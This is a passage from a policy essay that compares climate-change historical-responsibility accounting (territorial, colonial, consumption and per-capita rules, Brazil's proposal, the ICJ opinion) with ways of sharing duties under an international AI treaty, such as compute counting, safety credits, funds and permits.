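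In a negotiation over such a formula, China would have good reason to argue for counting only compute, and the United States for including releases. China's position would be much like Brazil's on forests, except that China could not claim to be neutral, because any serious AI treaty would give it duties from the start.

Running models for everyday use is probably also a large source of risk, since a model can do harm only when someone runs it. The lack of comparable usage figures is less of a problem for sharing duties than it seems, because most models run on the same kind of hardware used for training, often in the same data centres. Counting chips also sets an upper limit on the total computing done for training and everyday use. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips working at 40% of full speed can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations a year, whatever they are used for.

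Like an inverse model, a chip count therefore measures the total but cannot separate its causes. The total may be enough if a treaty needs only a rough share for each state. The count would still miss models that people run on their own laptops and phones, and this gap matters more as small models improve.

Military and intelligence agencies hide their AI work on purpose, whereas errors in governments' forest figures are mostly honest mistakes. Anyone with satellite images can check the forest figures. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are being used to design weapons or to run a commercial service.

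A formula based on reported activity would also reward this secrecy. If one of two states had 12% of their combined computing power and hid half of it, its apparent share would fall to about 6%, and the other state would take on the difference. Experts could estimate a range for Brazil's forest emissions, but no comparable range exists for a programme that may not exist. Negotiators would do better to address such programmes through inspections than to guess at a number.

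The climate work offers a more useful model for open-weight releases. Experts could publish each state's share with and without these releases, using both high and low estimates of their effect, before governments decide whether to count them. The conflict of interest would remain, but every government could see how much the choice changed each state's share.

### Could safety research earn credits, as forests do?

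Climate accounting credits countries for carbon that their forests absorb, and the credits can be large. According to Ito and colleagues, in the 1990s the United States reported a land-use uptake equal to about 12% of its emissions from fuel and cement, and fifteen European countries reported an uptake equal to about 7% of theirs. A state with many AI developers might similarly ask to subtract its safety research from its contribution to risk.

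A credit for safety would give states a reason to make their models safer, which a formula that counts only computing power does not. States might also publish more of their research if doing so reduced their duties. But the history of forest credits shows several ways such a credit could go wrong.

The first difficulty is giving credit for what would have happened anyway. Some forests grow faster without anyone's help, so the Kyoto rules reduced credits for forest management by 85% and capped them. A forest that absorbed 100 tonnes would have earned credit for 15 at most. Much AI safety work has a similar problem. Companies train their models to follow instructions reliably because customers will not pay for models that don't, and they would do so without any credit. Negotiators could apply a discount here too, but they would have no figures to base it on.

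Carbon in a forest can also return to the air. The UNFCCC (2001) circulated a proposal to treat carbon removals under Kyoto as temporary and to keep the country that used them responsible for any later emissions. The proposal would also have given no credit for the mere existence of carbon stocks. Both rules would suit AI. A safeguard that works today may fail against a new kind of attack or on a more capable model, so its credit should lapse when it stops working. A state should not earn credit each year for a technique its developers adopted long ago.

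Governments would probably also look for exceptions, as Australia and Canada did for wildfires. If a state earned credit for protecting its developers' models and hackers then stole one, the state would have an incentive to call the theft a disaster beyond its control and keep the credit. The wildfire rule at least excludes the regrowth along with the loss, and an AI version would likewise have to exclude the credit for security along with the theft.

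These problems are manageable in principle, unlike the deeper problem that safety research does not cancel risk the way absorbing carbon dioxide cancels emissions. A tonne absorbed in Sweden offsets a tonne emitted in India because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere. Safety research has no effect until developers use it, and a method that makes one model safer may do nothing for a reckless competitor's model. A state could therefore earn enough credits to bring its contribution to zero on paper while one of its companies was still building a catastrophically dangerous system.

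Credits would also mostly benefit the states that already have the most AI developers, because those states can afford the most safety research. Industrialised countries gained similarly from classing all their forest as managed.

A better precedent is Sweden's treatment of cement, which slowly absorbs carbon dioxide from the air after it is used. According to Lamb and colleagues, Sweden has reported an estimate of this uptake in a separate note since 2020 and left it out of its official total. States could report safety research in the same way, describing what they funded and which developers adopted it. Other governments could then take the work into account without counting it as an offset against risk.

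## Which state a contribution belongs to

Carbon Brief's *Revealed* (2023) recounts how Dutch planters on Sumatra began clearing forest in the 1860s to grow tobacco to sell in Europe and America. Even with perfect records of the trees they burned, it would be unclear which country should be held responsible for the carbon. The forest stood in what is now Indonesia, the Netherlands ruled the island, and most of the smokers lived elsewhere.

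Suppose forest in Dutch-ruled Indonesia was cleared to grow tobacco for smokers abroad. The territorial rule assigns the emissions to the country where they occurred, Indonesia. The consumption rule assigns them to the countries where people use the goods, here the smokers' countries. The colonial rule assigns them to the state that governed the territory at the time, the Netherlands. If a state has since broken up, a successor rule must also divide its past emissions among the states that replaced it.

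The territorial rule is the usual one under the climate convention and the Paris Agreement, according to Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024). It fits what governments can tax and regulate. But ships and aircraft on international routes burn fuel outside any state's territory, and most datasets leave those emissions out of every country's total. In one dataset that Beynon and colleagues use, they come to about 46 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, more than France has emitted within its own borders.

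Which rule to use is a policy choice. *Differentiating historical responsibilities for climate change* (Ellermann, Höhne and Müller, 2011) points out that even describing a set of emissions as China's requires a normative decision about what belongs to China.

### Borders that moved

In the 1997 proposal circulated by the UNFCCC, Brazil combined the emissions of territories that now form one state, such as France and French Guiana. It generally divided the emissions of dissolved states, such as Czechoslovakia, among their successors in proportion to the successors' 1990 emissions.

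Dividing a dissolved federation's past emissions by its successors' shares in the final year can make a successor responsible for coal it never burned. Suppose a federation emitted 1,000 units over its lifetime, 700 of them in a northern region whose mines later closed. If the north and south emitted equal amounts in the final year, each inherits 500 units, and the south is held responsible for 200 units that the north emitted.

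Höhne and colleagues had a similar problem with methane and nitrous oxide. For the years before 1990 they often had estimates only for 17 large regions, so they extended each country's figures backwards at its region's growth rate. If a region's methane emissions had doubled since 1930, they set each country's 1930 emissions at half its recent figure. This method applies today's borders to the past. The results can be badly wrong for a single country, but the errors mostly cancel out across a region.

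Ellermann and colleagues describe the same research group's assumption differently, as sovereign territory that changes over time, although Höhne co-wrote both works. In the carbon dioxide data, at least, colonial rule does not affect which state emissions are assigned to. All emissions from India's present territory under the British count as India's, and emissions from areas that Japan occupied from 1937 to 1945 count as China's.

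This makes little difference for China. About 80% of its emissions between 1890 and 2005 came after 1945, and only 10% came from the periods that Ellermann and colleagues consider contentious. They suggest that the same probably holds for most countries whose territory has changed little since 1945, but that is too optimistic for countries that lost an empire after that date.

### Emissions under colonial rule

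Carbon Brief, a British climate news site, combined national carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 with a database of which state ruled each territory in each year. It assigned all of a territory's emissions before independence to its ruler, on the grounds that the ruler had the final say over what happened there.

| | Share by territory | Share including colonies |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.0% | 5.1% |
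| Netherlands | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| European Union and United Kingdom | 14.7% | 18.7% |
| Africa | 6.9% | 5.2% |

When emissions under colonial rule are assigned to the ruling state, the United Kingdom takes on emissions from 46 former colonies and moves from eighth to fourth place in the world, overtaking India. India's total falls by 15% and Myanmar's by almost half. The change can be proportionally much larger for the ruler than for the colony. Land use in Indonesia under Dutch rule released 22 billion tonnes, about a quarter of Indonesia's total but 1.7 times what the Netherlands has emitted at home.

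The effect on groups of countries is smaller. Beynon and colleagues applied the same data on colonial rule to all greenhouse gases and found that Annex I's share of emissions since 1850 rises from 49–51% to 55–56%. The rule moves only 5% or 6% of the world's emissions from developing to industrialised countries, although it doubles the British share in one of their datasets, from 2.8% to 5.7%. Their colonial tables repeat the unadjusted temperature figures, so the tables don't show how shares of warming would change.

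Nearly all of the shift comes from land clearing. If one counts only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, assigning colonial emissions to the ruling state raises Annex I's share from 62% to 63% and the British share from 4.3% to 4.5%. Land use emitted more carbon dioxide than fossil fuels until 1947, the year India became independent. How much Britain or the Netherlands owes for its empire therefore depends on land-use estimates, which are the least reliable figures in the calculation.

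The Soviet Union is the main exception, because it lasted into the age of heavy fuel use. Carbon Brief assigns the emissions of all the Soviet republics to Russia, since Moscow made the important decisions. This rule raises Russia's share of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry from 6.8% to 9.3% in Beynon and colleagues' figures. Brazil's method would have divided the same emissions among all the successor states. Carbon Brief acknowledges that some people consider Soviet rule different in kind from European rule overseas.

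Whether the colonial rule is fair depends on what makes someone responsible. Ellermann and colleagues take two conditions from Aristotle, control over the action and knowledge of its effects. The first supports the colonial rule, because the people of Sumatra did not decide to turn their forest into tobacco fields. The second works against it, because most European colonies became independent before governments had any serious warning about the climate. A state that accepts ignorance as an excuse can therefore disregard nearly all colonial emissions. If emissions are counted only from 1990, the rule makes almost no difference.

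Both Carbon Brief and Beynon and colleagues think it is fair to attribute some of the emissions to the ruler, but not all. Splitting them equally would put the British share at about 4%. Nobody has proposed a principled way to set the split, and it probably should not be the same for a plantation that exported everything as for a farm that fed the local population.

### Goods made in one country and used in another

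A country can lower its territorial emissions by closing its steelworks and importing steel. The consumption rule removes that advantage by adding the emissions from making imported goods and subtracting those from making exports. The calculation requires detailed trade tables, which generally go back only to 1990 and cover only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry.

Counting emissions by consumption makes little difference for the years with data. Beynon and colleagues estimate that it would add at most two or three percentage points to developed countries' share of cumulative emissions. China's share falls by 1.1 points, and the United States' and Japan's each rise by 0.3. In the mid-2000s, up to a quarter of what China emitted each year came from making goods for export, but the proportion has since fallen to about a tenth.

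Longer records might not raise the rich countries' share much further. Exports accounted for 19% of Great Britain's energy use in 1890 and 16% of Germany's in 1913. Both countries would get credit for these exports, though many of the buyers were in other industrialised countries.

The stronger objection to the consumption rule is that both sides gain from trade. The importer gets the steel, and the exporter gets wages, profits and tax revenue. The exporter's government also decides whether the steelworks runs on coal. Assigning the emissions only to the importer would leave the government that can most easily reduce them with no reason to do so.

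### Totals or shares per person

All these rules produce a total for each country, and large populations tend to produce large totals. China and India have therefore pressed for measures that take account of population. Carbon Brief's figures, which include colonial emissions, show why:

| | Share of carbon dioxide since 1850 | Tonnes per person alive in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 1,560 |
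| China | 12% | 217 |
| United Kingdom | 5.1% | 1,922 |
| India | 2.9% | 52 |
| Netherlands | 1.4% | 2,014 |
| World | 100% | 318 |

China is the second-largest emitter in total but is well below the world average per person. In 2008 its government argued that developed countries should take responsibility for their accumulated emissions and their "current high per-capita emissions". Research institutes close to the government went further and promoted cumulative emissions per person as a measure of equity. Ellermann and colleagues also cite a 1999 Chinese study of Brazil's method that concluded that being singled out from other developing countries would not serve China's interests.

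India makes a similar case about future emissions. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, its environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, called "equitable access" to the remaining carbon budget non-negotiable, according to IANS's *Developed world must discharge climate-finance obligations, says India at COP31* (2026). The carbon budget is the carbon dioxide the world can still emit before warming passes a given limit. India has long argued that countries should share it in proportion to population.

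Beynon and colleagues accept that emissions per person raise ethical questions, but they reject cumulative emissions per person as a measure of historical responsibility. The climate responds to total emissions, and the per-person figure does not reflect a country's size. Suppose Country A has a million people, Country B has a billion, and both have emitted 100 tonnes per person. If equal figures mean equal responsibility, each country pays half of a $2 billion bill, which is $1,000 per person in A and $1 per person in B.

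Shares based on these per-person figures also depend on where borders run. If every Annex II country split into two identical halves, emissions would not change, but each half would keep the original country's per-person figure. The group's share of the sum of all countries' figures would therefore rise from 19–25% to 32–40%.

A country's historical emissions per person depend on how they are calculated. One can add up each year's emissions per person, divide all past emissions by today's population, or divide them by the sum of every year's population. Beynon and colleagues compare two countries with identical emissions per person throughout a century but populations growing by 1% and 2% a year. The slower-growing country's share is 50% by the first method, 55% by the second and 46% by the third.

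Defenders reply that borders are arbitrary, so fairness has to concern people rather than states. Carbon Brief makes this argument while accepting that only totals matter to the atmosphere. The objection about A and B also applies only if one treats the per-person figure as a share of the bill. Ellermann and colleagues avoid this by giving each person an allowance for emissions that do no harm and charging countries for the rest:

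responsibility = total emissions − (allowance per person × population)

With an allowance of 60 tonnes, A's excess is 40 million tonnes and B's is 40 billion. B pays a thousand times as much in total, but each person in either country pays about $2. Splitting A in half would not change what anyone pays. Ellermann and colleagues would also consider an extra allowance for people living in poverty, so that a country's rich could not avoid responsibility because its poor emit little.

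The anthropologist Jason Hickel used a version of this method in 2020. He gave everyone an equal share of a safe global budget, based on a carbon dioxide concentration of 350 parts per million, and calculated how far each country had exceeded its share by 2015. Annex I countries accounted for 90% of the excess. Beynon and colleagues note that some people have misreported this figure as a share of emissions, and that the early end date favours developing countries. Hickel expected China to exceed its share soon.

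The allowance method answers the objection about population, but the shares depend heavily on the size of the allowance. Suppose two countries with equal populations have emitted 60 and 40 units. Without an allowance, their shares are 60% and 40%. If each country has an allowance of 30 units, the shares become 75% and 25%. If the allowance is 40 units, the first country's share is 100%. Governments that agreed to use this method would probably spend most of the negotiation arguing about the size of the allowance.

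### Assigning an AI model to a state

A treaty could attribute AI activities to the state where a model is trained, the state where its developer is based, or the states where people use it. These can all be different, as with Stargate UAE, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi. Under the plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 builds the site, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it with American-designed chips. OpenAI said the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population.

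| Climate rule | AI counterpart | State charged for Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Where emissions occur | Where the computers are | United Arab Emirates |
| Who governed the territory | Who controls the model | Mainly the United States |
| Where people use the goods | Where people use the model | Many, including India and Pakistan |

The planned one gigawatt of capacity would power about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. That is about a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated China had at the end of 2025. A single site could therefore make the Emirates look like a major AI power under the territorial rule but leave its share almost unchanged under a rule based on the developer. Under the colonial rule's test of who has the final say, the contribution would belong mostly to the United States, whose companies run the models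 and whose government licenses the chip exports. But the Emirates could also shut the site down, so control is partly shared.

Location is the easiest of these to verify, and inspectors already need the host state's consent. It is also easy to manipulate, because a developer can move its training abroad, much as a rich country can lower its domestic emissions by importing steel. Assigning contributions to the developer's home state closes that loophole, but companies can change hands. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and a treaty would have to decide whether DeepMind's earlier work counted as British or American. Assigning them to the users' states makes the least sense for the risk of a model escaping human control, which can arise before anyone outside the company has used the model. It makes more sense for misuse, which the user's government is often best placed to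 police.

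## From a share of the cause to a share of the duty

Even if every government agreed that a country had caused 10% of global warming, the country would not automatically owe 10% of the cost of dealing with it. That conclusion needs a moral argument with four premises:

1. The state caused a given share of the warming.
2. Those who cause harm should bear its cost.
3. It is fair to charge today's state for its past.
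4. The charge should be proportional to the share.

A government that rejects any of these can refuse the bill.

### Whether the state did the harm

Companies and households burned most of the fossil fuel, often without any government decision. The usual reply is that governments licensed the mines, taxed the fuel and could have restricted its use, and that climate treaties place duties on states. This reply is convincing for recent decades but less so for the 19th century, when governments regulated industry lightly.

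Another objection is that some emissions do no harm, because oceans and plants absorb part of what people emit. *Developing countries call for historical responsibility as basis for Copenhagen Outcome* (Stilwell and Lim, 2009) describes a formula based on this idea, which India presented at a UN briefing in June 2009. India's representative, Prodipto Ghosh, treated 2 tonnes per person per year as harmless and counted only what a country had emitted above that level since 1850. On this measure, the industrialised countries all had a positive responsibility and the developing countries a negative one. To reach a world average of 2 tonnes in 2050, the United States would have to cut its emissions by 185% from the 1990 level, and the United Kingdom by 246%.

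Ghosh's physical point is partly right, but there is no fixed harmless amount of emissions. Oceans and plants absorb as much carbon dioxide as they do today only because the air already holds so much extra, and in 1850 they absorbed far less. The formula also gives a country credit for emissions it was too poor to produce.

### Whether the polluter should pay

The familiar objection to making polluters pay is that early emitters did not know about the harm. Brazil's delegate replied in 2009 that the polluter pays principle also applies to polluters who did not know they were polluting, according to the negotiation bulletin *AWG-LCA 5 and AWG-KP 7 Highlights*. The philosopher Henry Shue similarly said at the June briefing that someone who harms others unknowingly is still responsible but does not deserve punishment.

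The American envoy Todd Stern rejected this at the Copenhagen climate conference that December. Scientific American's *Copenhagen* quotes him as recognising his country's "historical role" but denying "guilt or culpability or reparations". Shue's distinction answers the part about guilt, since a driver who causes an accident may owe damages without being a criminal. But it does not show that a state owes reparations, the part that would cost the United States money.

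The main rival view is that countries should share the duty according to their ability to pay. If a rich and a poor country have each caused 5% of the warming, equal bills would barely affect the rich one but could force the poor one to close schools. Using ability to pay also requires no emission records going back to 1850 and no judgment about what past emitters knew about warming.

An ability-to-pay rule charges two equally rich countries the same amount, even if one has caused ten times as much warming. The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* also argues that without historical responsibility, poor countries find it harder to present their claims as a matter of accountability rather than discretionary assistance. The distinction matters because a country can cut aid when its budget is tight, but it would still owe a debt.

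Most practical schemes use both principles. Dellink, den Elzen and colleagues (2009), in *Sharing the burden of financing adaptation to climate change*, apply historical responsibility and capacity to pay to the costs of adaptation. The British think tank ODI divides the $100 billion a year that rich countries promised for climate finance by population, national income and emissions since 1990. Lemmet (2026), in *After Belém, rebuilding Rio*, reports that France paid well over its fair share in 2023 on this measure, while the United States paid far too little. (Lemmet is a former French environment ambassador.)

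A formula that combines historical responsibility with income still needs weights. If a state caused 60% of the harm but has 30% of the income, its share of the duty can be anything from 30% to 60%, and each extra ten percentage points of weight on history adds three percentage points to that share. Governments would probably argue about the weights much as they now argue about start dates.

### Whether a state can inherit the bill

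Most of the people who emitted greenhouse gases in 1900 are dead, and their descendants did not choose to burn the coal. According to IISD's *A Special Report on Selected Side Events at the UNFCCC SB30* (2009), Shue described this as the complaint that historical responsibility creates a crime after the fact.

He answered that if his father had left him a suit without paying for it, he would have to pay the tailor or return the suit. States also routinely honour old obligations. Britain finished repaying its First World War bonds in 2015, although hardly anyone who had voted for the war was still alive.

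The example supports a limited debt, since an heir who has the suit owes at most what it is worth. This is close to the philosopher Simon Caney's proposal to charge people who were excusably ignorant no more than they benefited. A country can't return its industrialisation the way an heir can return a suit, and some of the benefits, such as vaccines, went to people elsewhere. Still, it seems hard to defend keeping inherited wealth while accepting none of the inherited costs.

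### Why the charge should be proportional

Even someone who accepts all this might conclude only that rich countries should act first and do more. Negotiators have used "historical responsibility" both in this loose sense and in the strict sense of a calculated share. The strict version can require cuts of more than 100%, a problem already present in Brazil's 1997 formula.

Martin Khor of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, accepted this consequence at the 2009 briefing. He calculated that if the world halved its emissions by 2050 and developing countries kept their emissions per person constant, industrialised countries would have to cut theirs by 213%. He proposed separating the cuts assigned to a state from the cuts it makes at home, so that a rich country could cut its own emissions to zero and pay other countries to do the rest.

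Khor also estimated that industrialised countries had emitted 159 billion tonnes of carbon more than their fair share by 2008, and he valued this excess at about $24 trillion, using a price of $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Turning the duty into a payment solves the problem of impossible cuts, but no finance minister would have agreed to pay that much. Proportionality is probably the premise that governments find easiest to reject, because they can admit to a large share of the cause and still say that it obliges them to lead rather than to pay a matching share.

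### From the Bonn briefing to Paris

The June 2009 briefing in Bonn, which Pakistan had suggested at the previous session, was the first prominent use of the MATCH group's results after the group finished its work. Bolivia demanded payment of a "climate debt", and China wanted equal cumulative emissions per person. Australia replied that no single metric could capture a country's responsibilities and capabilities. The Copenhagen conference that year ended without a binding agreement.

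In 2010 the Cancún conference adopted a decision stating that developed countries must take the lead "owing to this historical responsibility". Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, calls this the only reference to historical responsibility in any decision under the climate treaties. Mexico, which chaired the conference, had written the text itself and presented it in the final hours for governments to accept or reject. Rajamani thinks the phrase would probably not have survived negotiation.

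Brazil tried again in Warsaw in November 2013. The Government of Brazil's *Development of a Reference Methodology on Historical Responsibilities by the IPCC* (2013) asked the IPCC for a simple method of estimating each country's contribution to warming since 1850, covering all sectors and all the gases in the Kyoto Protocol. Governments would have consulted the figures at home while deciding what to offer for the agreement due in 2015, whereas the 1997 formula was meant to set targets.

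Brazil's delegate told the meeting that Brazil wanted a reference table rather than an indicator for commitments, Chiew reported in *SBSTA*, a bulletin named after the convention's scientific advisory body. This was a little disingenuous, because Brazil's paper also proposed that an expert group calculate countries' contributions and that governments use the estimates when examining one another's pledges.

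The Group of 77 and China adopted the proposal as their own. Morales (2013), in *U.S., EU, Reject Brazilian Call for Climate Equity Metric*, counts 130 nations in favour. The United States, the European Union, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland, Norway and Israel opposed taking it up in that body. The United States said the IPCC would need at least two years and that a focus on the past would give some countries an excuse to do less. The European Union wanted a measure that also included present and future emissions.

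The objection about time was reasonable for the IPCC, since Brazil wanted the method within about seven months, but it was a poor reason for not doing the calculation at all. Niklas Höhne, who had worked on the MATCH results, told Reuters that all the data was available and that its interpretation was a political question. Doyle and Szabo, in *Rich Nations Spurn Call to Use History to Guide U.N. Climate Deal*, point to a different worry, that assigning responsibility could look like admitting liability for floods and droughts.

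The rich countries' complaint that historical responsibility looks only backwards had more substance. According to Scientific American, Stern argued that responsibility must also include the future emissions that countries "lock in" with the infrastructure they are building. The Climate Action Network, an alliance of environmental groups that welcomed Brazil's move, also thought responsibility was necessary but not sufficient, and wanted it used alongside indicators such as capability and development need.

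Chiew reports in *SBSTA concludes with divergences over several issues* that the advisory body closed the item without agreement. The figures that the rich countries kept out were moving in their favour. Doyle and Szabo cite a projection that developing countries' share of all emissions would rise from 48% to 51% by 2020.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no lists of countries and no formula. Every state sets its own target and explains why it is "fair and ambitious". A review every five years assesses the world's collective progress but does not compare any state's effort with a fair share. Governments therefore decide at home, as Brazil had proposed, but without the common figures that were supposed to inform them.

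The old lists still seem to influence what governments consider fair. Climate Strategies' *Fairness in the eyes of parties to the Paris Agreement* describes a statistical analysis of more than 160 parties in which Annex I membership predicted views on fairness better than past emissions or capacity to pay did. These factors overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. But the result suggests that governments defend the category that determines their duties, and that a better estimate of their contributions might not change many minds.

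### What the Court settled

The International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is not binding, but governments and judges take such opinions seriously. The Court said that states must share the burdens equitably, taking into account their "historical and current contributions to cumulative GHG emissions" as well as their capabilities and national circumstances. It also said that the standard for judging a state's self-set target depends on, among other things, that state's historical contributions. It gave no formula or weights and did not divide up the remaining carbon budget.

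Commentators disagree about how much this achieved. Rajamani, who advised Vanuatu in the case, thinks the Court settled that past emissions are a basis for differentiating between states, even though the climate treaties contain little text to support this. Verfassungsblog's *Cooperation Without Justice?* (2025) calls the result "differentiation without quantification" and criticizes the Court for avoiding the question of who pays and how much. The Global Observatory argues that the opinion may weaken poor countries' position, because the Court gave present capability more practical weight than past emissions.

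This last criticism is well supported. The Court's explanation of how much care a state must take to prevent environmental harm relied mainly on the state's capabilities and did not say whether past emissions raise the standard. Rajamani finds the omission "telling". The commentators largely agree about what the Court wrote, but differ over whether it matters more that the Court named a criterion or that it did not define the criterion's effect. A state can still argue that its past emissions count for very little, though it can no longer plausibly call them irrelevant.

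The Court also described states as lying on a spectrum, with some developing countries now able to do much more. Judge Xue objected that this "in between" group, which she counted at 110 states, had no credible criteria and no basis in the treaties. Lemmet's figures show why the Court found the old lists inadequate. Twenty-four countries outside the 1992 list of donors now have an income per person at least as high as that of Greece, the poorest donor on the list.

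Governments have so far used the opinion to demand faster action rather than to calculate shares. At the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, more than eighty countries used it to press for a roadmap away from fossil fuels, according to the Global Observatory, but major producers kept the roadmap out of the final decision. India's call for equitable access to the remaining carbon budget predates the opinion and does not depend on it. The opinion may matter more in national courts, where, according to Rajamani, lawyers are already using it effectively.

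### Dividing a fund or a compute budget

A proportional share makes sense only if the duty comes in amounts, and money is the clearest case. Suppose an AI treaty created a fund of $1 billion a year for inspections and safety research. States could divide the cost in proportion to their installed AI computing power, or they could use the scale for the UN's regular budget, which mostly reflects national income and under which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%.

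| Basis for sharing | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power | $720 million | $100 million | $180 million |
| UN budget scale | $220 million | $200 million | $580 million |
| Half of each | $470 million | $150 million | $380 million |

Computing power seems the fairer basis here, because the fund pays for precautions against an activity that takes place mostly in one country. Under the UN scale, states with almost no AI industry would pay much of the cost of inspecting American data centres.

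A compute budget can also be divided among states, but Brazil's rule would require every state to make a cut close to the average. The United Kingdom's cut was so large because its share of emissions was far bigger when past emissions were counted. AI computing has grown so fast that counting past computing would not change any state's share that much.

Suppose the United States and China use 88 and 12 units of compute, and a treaty cuts the total from 100 to 60. If each country's cut is proportional to its contribution, the United States gives up 35.2 units and China 4.8, leaving them with 52.8 and 7.2, the same shares as before. A rule meant to put the burden on early industrialisers would thus preserve the leader's advantage. Climate negotiators call this grandfathering, and developing countries have good reason to dislike it. Equal shares per person would instead give China about 48 units,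 four times what it uses now, and the United States about 12. Neither government would accept the other's preferred rule without a large concession elsewhere.

### Duties that can't be divided

Some of the most important AI duties are all-or-nothing. A state with 10% of the world's AI computing power can't usefully open just a tenth of its data centres to inspectors, because its developers could hide a forbidden training run in the rest. Only the number of inspections and their cost can vary with how much hardware the state has.

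A ban on training above a threshold works the same way. Kyoto could exempt developing countries because the harm from their emissions was proportional to the amount they emitted. For AI, exempting states with small past contributions could defeat the purpose of the ban. The planned Stargate site in Abu Dhabi would have the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. At 40% of full speed, it could perform 10²⁷ operations, the most lenient limit in the draft treaties, in about six weeks. A dangerous model trained there would pose as much risk as one trained in Texas, even though the United Arab Emirates would have almost no historical responsibility.

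Even if every state accepts such a duty, the terms could differ. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries money and ten extra years to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, but did not permanently exempt them. A ten-year delay would be far too long for AI, but helping states pay for inspections would not weaken the ban.

### What AI proposals use instead of the past

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends sharing responsibilities according to each country's development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation". It does not include past contribution among these criteria. It also recommends that the leading developers assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and notes that 118 of the UN's 193 members had not taken part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives.

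The proposal doesn't specify which of its criteria takes priority when they conflict. China, for example, counts as a developing country by some measures of development but is second in the world by technological capacity, so it would be in much the same position as the "in between" states in the Court's opinion.

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a more precise scheme, in which a regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. If a careful developer had a multiplier of 0.5 and a careless one had 2, a 100-unit training run would require 50 permits from the first and 200 from the second. This would remove one unfairness of a plain charge on compute, under which careless developers pay no more than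 careful ones for the same amount of compute.

The multiplier requires a risk estimate that evaluators have so far been unable to make precise. Trading also creates a problem that carbon markets don't have, because one company could buy most of the permits and carry out a single enormous and dangerous run without breaking the overall cap. A permit system would therefore need a separate limit on each run, which brings back a duty that nobody can divide or trade.

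Christoph would use the revenue from permit auctions to build up auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them. This resembles Brazil's clean development fund, except that the money would go where capacity is missing rather than where past contributions are largest. The permits charge only for current training, but this leaves out little because nearly all training compute is recent.

There is also a moral reason to leave out the past. The four premises fit AI unevenly. Inheritance is hardly a problem, since most of the companies that trained earlier models still exist and still profit from them. But AI has not caused the catastrophe that a treaty would aim to prevent, so there is no such damage to repair. That leaves the more modest principle that those who create a risk should pay for precautions against it, and this principle concerns what they are doing now.

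### The states that would have to agree

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a contribution metric assigns the largest share of the duty to the states whose participation matters most. An AI treaty without the United States would cover 28% of the world's AI computing power, and one without either the United States or China would cover 18%.

The Kyoto Protocol is usually cited as a warning. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any protocol that bound industrialised countries but set no commitments for developing ones in the same period. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. *After Paris* (Perlo 2025) blames this on negotiators who were too optimistic about ratification and underestimated the anger over China's exemption. That anger has lasted, and in 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act.

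In that case, Congress objected mostly to a competitor being exempt from emissions cuts, not to the size of the American cut. Brazil's formula would have required a 23% cut from the United States, against an average of 20%, and the Kyoto Protocol required a smaller one. This suggests that the United States might accept a large share of an AI duty if China also had a substantial one, but might reject even a small share if China had none.

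The size of the bill could still matter. Suppose a treaty costs $10 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in ten thousand. If the United States values its own loss from such a catastrophe at $50 trillion, the treaty is worth $5 billion a year to it. The United States would then accept a bill of $2.2 billion based on the UN scale but refuse one of $7.2 billion based on computing power. If the rest of the world gains another $15 billion a year, the treaty's total benefit is twice its cost, yet insisting on the larger bill would destroy it. A government that thought the danger ten times greater would accept either bill, so the consent problem is partly a disagreement about the size of the risk.

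Governments sometimes pay reluctant states to join a treaty. In climate talks, the money was supposed to go from rich countries to poor ones, which was fair and also gave poor countries a reason to join. For AI, the states that most need persuading are among the richest and have contributed the most to the risk, so paying them would reverse the polluter pays principle. Another option is to restrict trade with states that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone-destroying chemicals. This could work for AI because developers depend on chipmaking equipment and factories in only a few countries. But several of those countries depend on the United States for their defence, so they may be unwilling to restrict trade with it.

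The Paris Agreement dealt with the consent problem by letting each state choose its own target. This could work for an AI fund, where a low pledge only makes the fund smaller. It would not work for a limit on training, because developers could move their largest runs to whichever state had chosen the highest limit.
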